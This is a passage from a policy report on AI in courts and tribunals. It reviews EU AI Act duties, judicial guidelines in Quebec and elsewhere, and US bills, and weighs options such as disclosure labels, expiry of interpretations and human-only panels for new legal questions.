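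Retraining may also trigger a fresh check. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Systems that learn in use are exempt from this for changes that the developer planned and assessed beforehand. The two kinds of system therefore face different duties:

| Duty | System that learns while in use | Fixed model, retrained between releases |
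|---|---|---|
| Limit feedback loops (Article 15) | yes | no, on a plain reading |
| Examine training data for bias (Article 10) | yes | yes |
| New assessment after changes (Article 43) | not for changes assessed in advance | only if the new version is a substantial modification |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, and they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Systems released before then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

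Suppose a court adopts a drafting model in early 2027 and retrains it every January. If retraining doesn't count as a significant design change, the developer could release three new versions before it had to comply. With the one-point bias and λ of 0.8 from the earlier example, the third version would have moved 2.4 points.

Once the duties apply, developers will also have to monitor their systems in use. The European Commission's *Recital 155* presents this monitoring as a way to address risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring could also reveal drift from one fixed version to the next, but only if the developer compared the model's outputs with decisions made without it.

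### What judges may do with AI

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* ("Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Judges"), dated 31 August 2026, apply to the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. Judges must not use generative AI to determine an outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision. They may use it to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, to write a purely descriptive summary, or to find information in a particular document. They may also use it to correct or translate their own writing, except draft judgments.

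The guidelines are worded more firmly than their legal status suggests. Both the guidelines and the courts' announcement, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describe them as recommendations. They set no penalty and do not require judges to tell the parties about permitted uses.

The courts also allow some AI-assisted rulings, since a judge may use a checked AI summary for the descriptive part of a text. A model may help report what a witness said, but it may not select what is relevant. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A two-page summary of a 300-page transcript omits nearly everything, and if it omits the neighbour who saw Marlow's sick son, it in effect treats the neighbour as irrelevant.

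An optional checklist attached to the guidelines includes whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. If judges did this routinely, their saved notes would be close to the blind decisions an agency needs to measure drift. Peter Lauwers, a judge of Ontario's Court of Appeal, recommended a similar order of work in June 2026, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). He cited studies in which people who started with AI understood the problem poorly.

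The Superior Court of Québec, one of the same courts, had recently allowed more use of AI in a pilot that gave 22 judges access to nine specialised tools from December 2025 to March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). The judges could use the tools for legal research, translation and help with writing, but not for the final drafting of judgments. The writing assistant was the most popular, with 479 sessions. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% said they would be comfortable continuing to use such tools within a clear framework. All the judges had volunteered, and the court dropped its planned control group, so the pilot shows that these judges liked the tools but not whether the tools affected the quality of their judgments.

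The pilot also gives a reason to doubt that strict guidelines will end AI use. Before it started, nine of the 13 judges surveyed were already using AI occasionally or regularly. According to the August guidelines, no court had an authorised AI tool of its own, so judges who wanted AI help had only consumer products to use.

Rules elsewhere differ mainly on legal research. Torys' *Is AI judging me?* compares early guidance from the UK and New Zealand. The UK's December 2023 version accepted AI for summaries and administrative tasks but did not recommend it for legal research and analysis, whereas New Zealand's courts allowed such research with extra care. The Canadian Judicial Council's *AI Guidelines* (2024) leave decisions exclusively to judges but acknowledge that some already use AI to work more efficiently. The Council of Europe's published draft guidelines would guarantee access to a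 human judge and ensure that generative AI's output is never binding.

US guidance is generally more encouraging. In August 2026, four judges and a law professor published a guide to help judges use AI in keeping with judicial ethics (eDiscovery Today, *Judicious Judge's Guide*, 2026). An advisory committee of New York's state courts reported in December 2025 that generative AI could "improve the administration of justice" (NYSBA, *AI and the Courts*).

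In a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, only three Canadian courts said they had rules for law clerks' use of generative AI, while the magazine counted 21 courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants. A clerk's research memo may influence a ruling more than either side's brief, and the parties never see it.

### Bills and stalled rules in the United States

Careless use of AI can introduce fabricated legal authority into court decisions. A New York bill, state senator Michelle Hinchey's S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt such authority in a written decision. Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) explains that using AI would not in itself be misconduct, despite the headline. Good-faith interpretation and trivial errors would be exempt.

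The word "adopt" could cover a judge who signs an order that a lawyer drafted, as in the California pet custody case and the Georgia cases. But a judge who merely failed to check might be negligent, not reckless. The bill also would not affect a ruling that cites only real cases but applies them too strictly. The bill was introduced in late November 2026 and has not become law. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, so Hinchey will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by then.

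New York legislators are also considering the State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2026), introduced in April, which would require litigants to disclose generative AI use in civil actions. Courts can already punish the most obvious abuses. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a January 2026 case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer and a litigant over 23 fabricated cases.

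Federal courts have made less progress. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that their effort to write AI rules has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and disagreement about how to define AI. Officials are moving towards shelving the project but have not formally abandoned it.

The California Senate was due to vote in January 2026 on a bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026).

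Only the EU rules deal directly with the use of past outputs to train later models:

| Rule | Effect on the case at hand | Effect on training with the finished ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal, overruling and per incuriam | removes the ruling's legal force or lets a later court ignore it | none |
| Quebec guidelines | limit how the judge uses AI | none; they cover only what the judge enters into a tool |
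| New York bill S.10741 | makes reckless use of invented authority misconduct | none directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | none directly | developers must examine the data for certain biases |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | none directly | developers must limit loops, but only in systems that keep learning |

The Quebec guidelines require judges to check that a tool's settings prevent its developer from training on what they type. This protects confidential information. A judge may not give a chatbot a draft judgment, but the guidelines don't stop the chatbot's developer from training on the judgment once the court publishes it.

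### Denying precedential force

Lawmakers could go further and provide that AI-assisted rulings bind nobody. No evidence from courts shows how this or the other measures below would work, so the arguments for and against them rest on reasoning and simple calculations.

The measure would matter most in appeal courts, where a single ruling can bind many judges. It would prevent a model's mistake from becoming binding before anyone had independently examined it. It would change nothing in Marlow's agency, where rulings are already non-precedential and officers copy them anyway. Developers could also still train models on the rulings.

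A rule's reach depends on what counts as AI assistance. If it covered research, it could affect rulings, many of them carefully reasoned, by nearly a third of the US federal judges in the December 2025 survey. If it covered only drafting, it would apply to about one in fifty of those judges and would not account for the influence of research tools.

The losing side in any later case would also have a reason to investigate how an unwelcome precedent was written. It might demand the judge's search history, which courts normally protect as part of confidential deliberations. And if a highest court's answer to a disputed question bound nobody, lower courts would go on disagreeing, and people would have to pay for another case to settle the same point.

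A narrower rule would withhold binding force only from rulings in which a model drafted the legal reasons, until another panel reached the same conclusion without AI. That would keep most of the benefit but require a second hearing for each important ruling.

### Mandatory disclosure

A less drastic safeguard would be for courts to disclose AI use on their rulings. Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, already requires a similar statement from parties, at the top of any document that AI generated at least in part. Jill Presser, an Ontario judge, told the June webinar that courts should explain to the public how they will and will not use AI.

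Disclosing the use of AI may not damage public trust. Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more an AI was involved in it. Telling them about the automation or adding human oversight removed this effect.

Officials who have to disclose their use of AI may still be worse off for doing so. Suppose a drafting model saves an officer two hours per ruling, and each labelled ruling has a one-in-five chance of an extra review that takes the officer 15 hours. Labelling a ruling then adds three hours of work on average, more than the model saves, so the officer is better off not using the model or hiding its use. The agency could remove that incentive by reviewing labelled and unlabelled rulings at the same rate, or by having its software apply the labels automatically.

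Hidden use would also make the labels unreliable for developers. If a model helped with 600 of 1,000 rulings and officers left the label off 40% of those, 640 rulings would have no AI label, and 240 of them would be AI-assisted. A developer who treated all 640 as purely human would misclassify more than a third of them.

Some missing labels would be honest mistakes. The Canadian Judicial Council notes that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, because so many products now include it. But a labelling rule that covers every spelling suggestion would put the same label on nearly every ruling, and readers would soon ignore it.

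### Expiry dates and periodic review

An expiry date on legal interpretations would address frozen norms. For example, a reading of "good cause" could lapse after five years unless somebody decided the question again. Officers could then no longer refuse people for lack of a clinic note just because their predecessors did.

An agency with 300 settled readings would have to reconsider 60 a year. If three officers each spent six hours on every question, the work would take 1,080 hours, well over half of one officer's working year. Under pressure, the agency might ask its model to draft the renewals, and the old readings would then be renewed without anyone reconsidering them.

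Good rules would lapse along with bad ones. A claimant cut off by a flood could lose a well-established exception because nobody had renewed it in time. People with some choice over when to bring a case could wait for an unfavourable rule to expire, but someone whose benefit has stopped can't.

Legal expiry also would not affect a trained model unless the developer removed expired rulings from the training data, and even then the effect would be slow. In the earlier example, where the model is 20 points behind the standard and λ is 0.8, training each version on only the last five rounds of rulings would still leave a gap of about 10 points after ten retrainings.

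Periodic review is an alternative that takes less work, because a rule stays in force until somebody finds a reason to change it. The agency could halve the work by reviewing only the 30 readings that appear in the most drafts each year. This selection would find frozen norms that affect many people sooner than a random one would, but it might never include rare exceptions.

Review also needs an institution with the power to carry it out. An agency can reconsider its own policy at any time, but courts generally have to wait for a dispute, and US federal courts cannot give opinions on abstract questions. Reviewers would have to work without the old rulings at first, or they might find the familiar answer convincing. Large organisations could prepare evidence for every review, while claimants like Marlow would probably not know one was taking place.

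### Human-only courts for new questions

Judges could also decide new questions without AI and leave routine cases to AI-assisted courts. This would focus human effort on the first few rulings, which can settle a question for later judges. In the earlier cascade example, a rule that began with two judges adopting the model's answer was wrong 30% of the time. If three judges, each right 70% of the time, instead formed their views separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 22% of the time, or about 16% with five judges.

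At six hours per judge, a five-judge panel needs 30 hours of judges' time for each question, so fifty new questions a year would take 1,500 hours. The claimants who raised them, whose circumstances are unusual, would wait for a panel while everyone else got a quick answer. The panel would not be fully independent of AI either, because it would read lawyers' filings and earlier rulings that models had helped to write.

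Somebody also has to recognise when a case raises a new question. Flood cases are easy to spot, but an appeal from a claimant without a clinic note looks like the 400 before it, even after clinics have stopped issuing notes. A model or clerk who sorted cases by how closely they resembled old ones would send it to the routine court. Giving claimants the right to ask for a human-only hearing would catch some of these cases, if the agency explained in the refusal letter which rule it had applied and gave them a chance to say what had changed.
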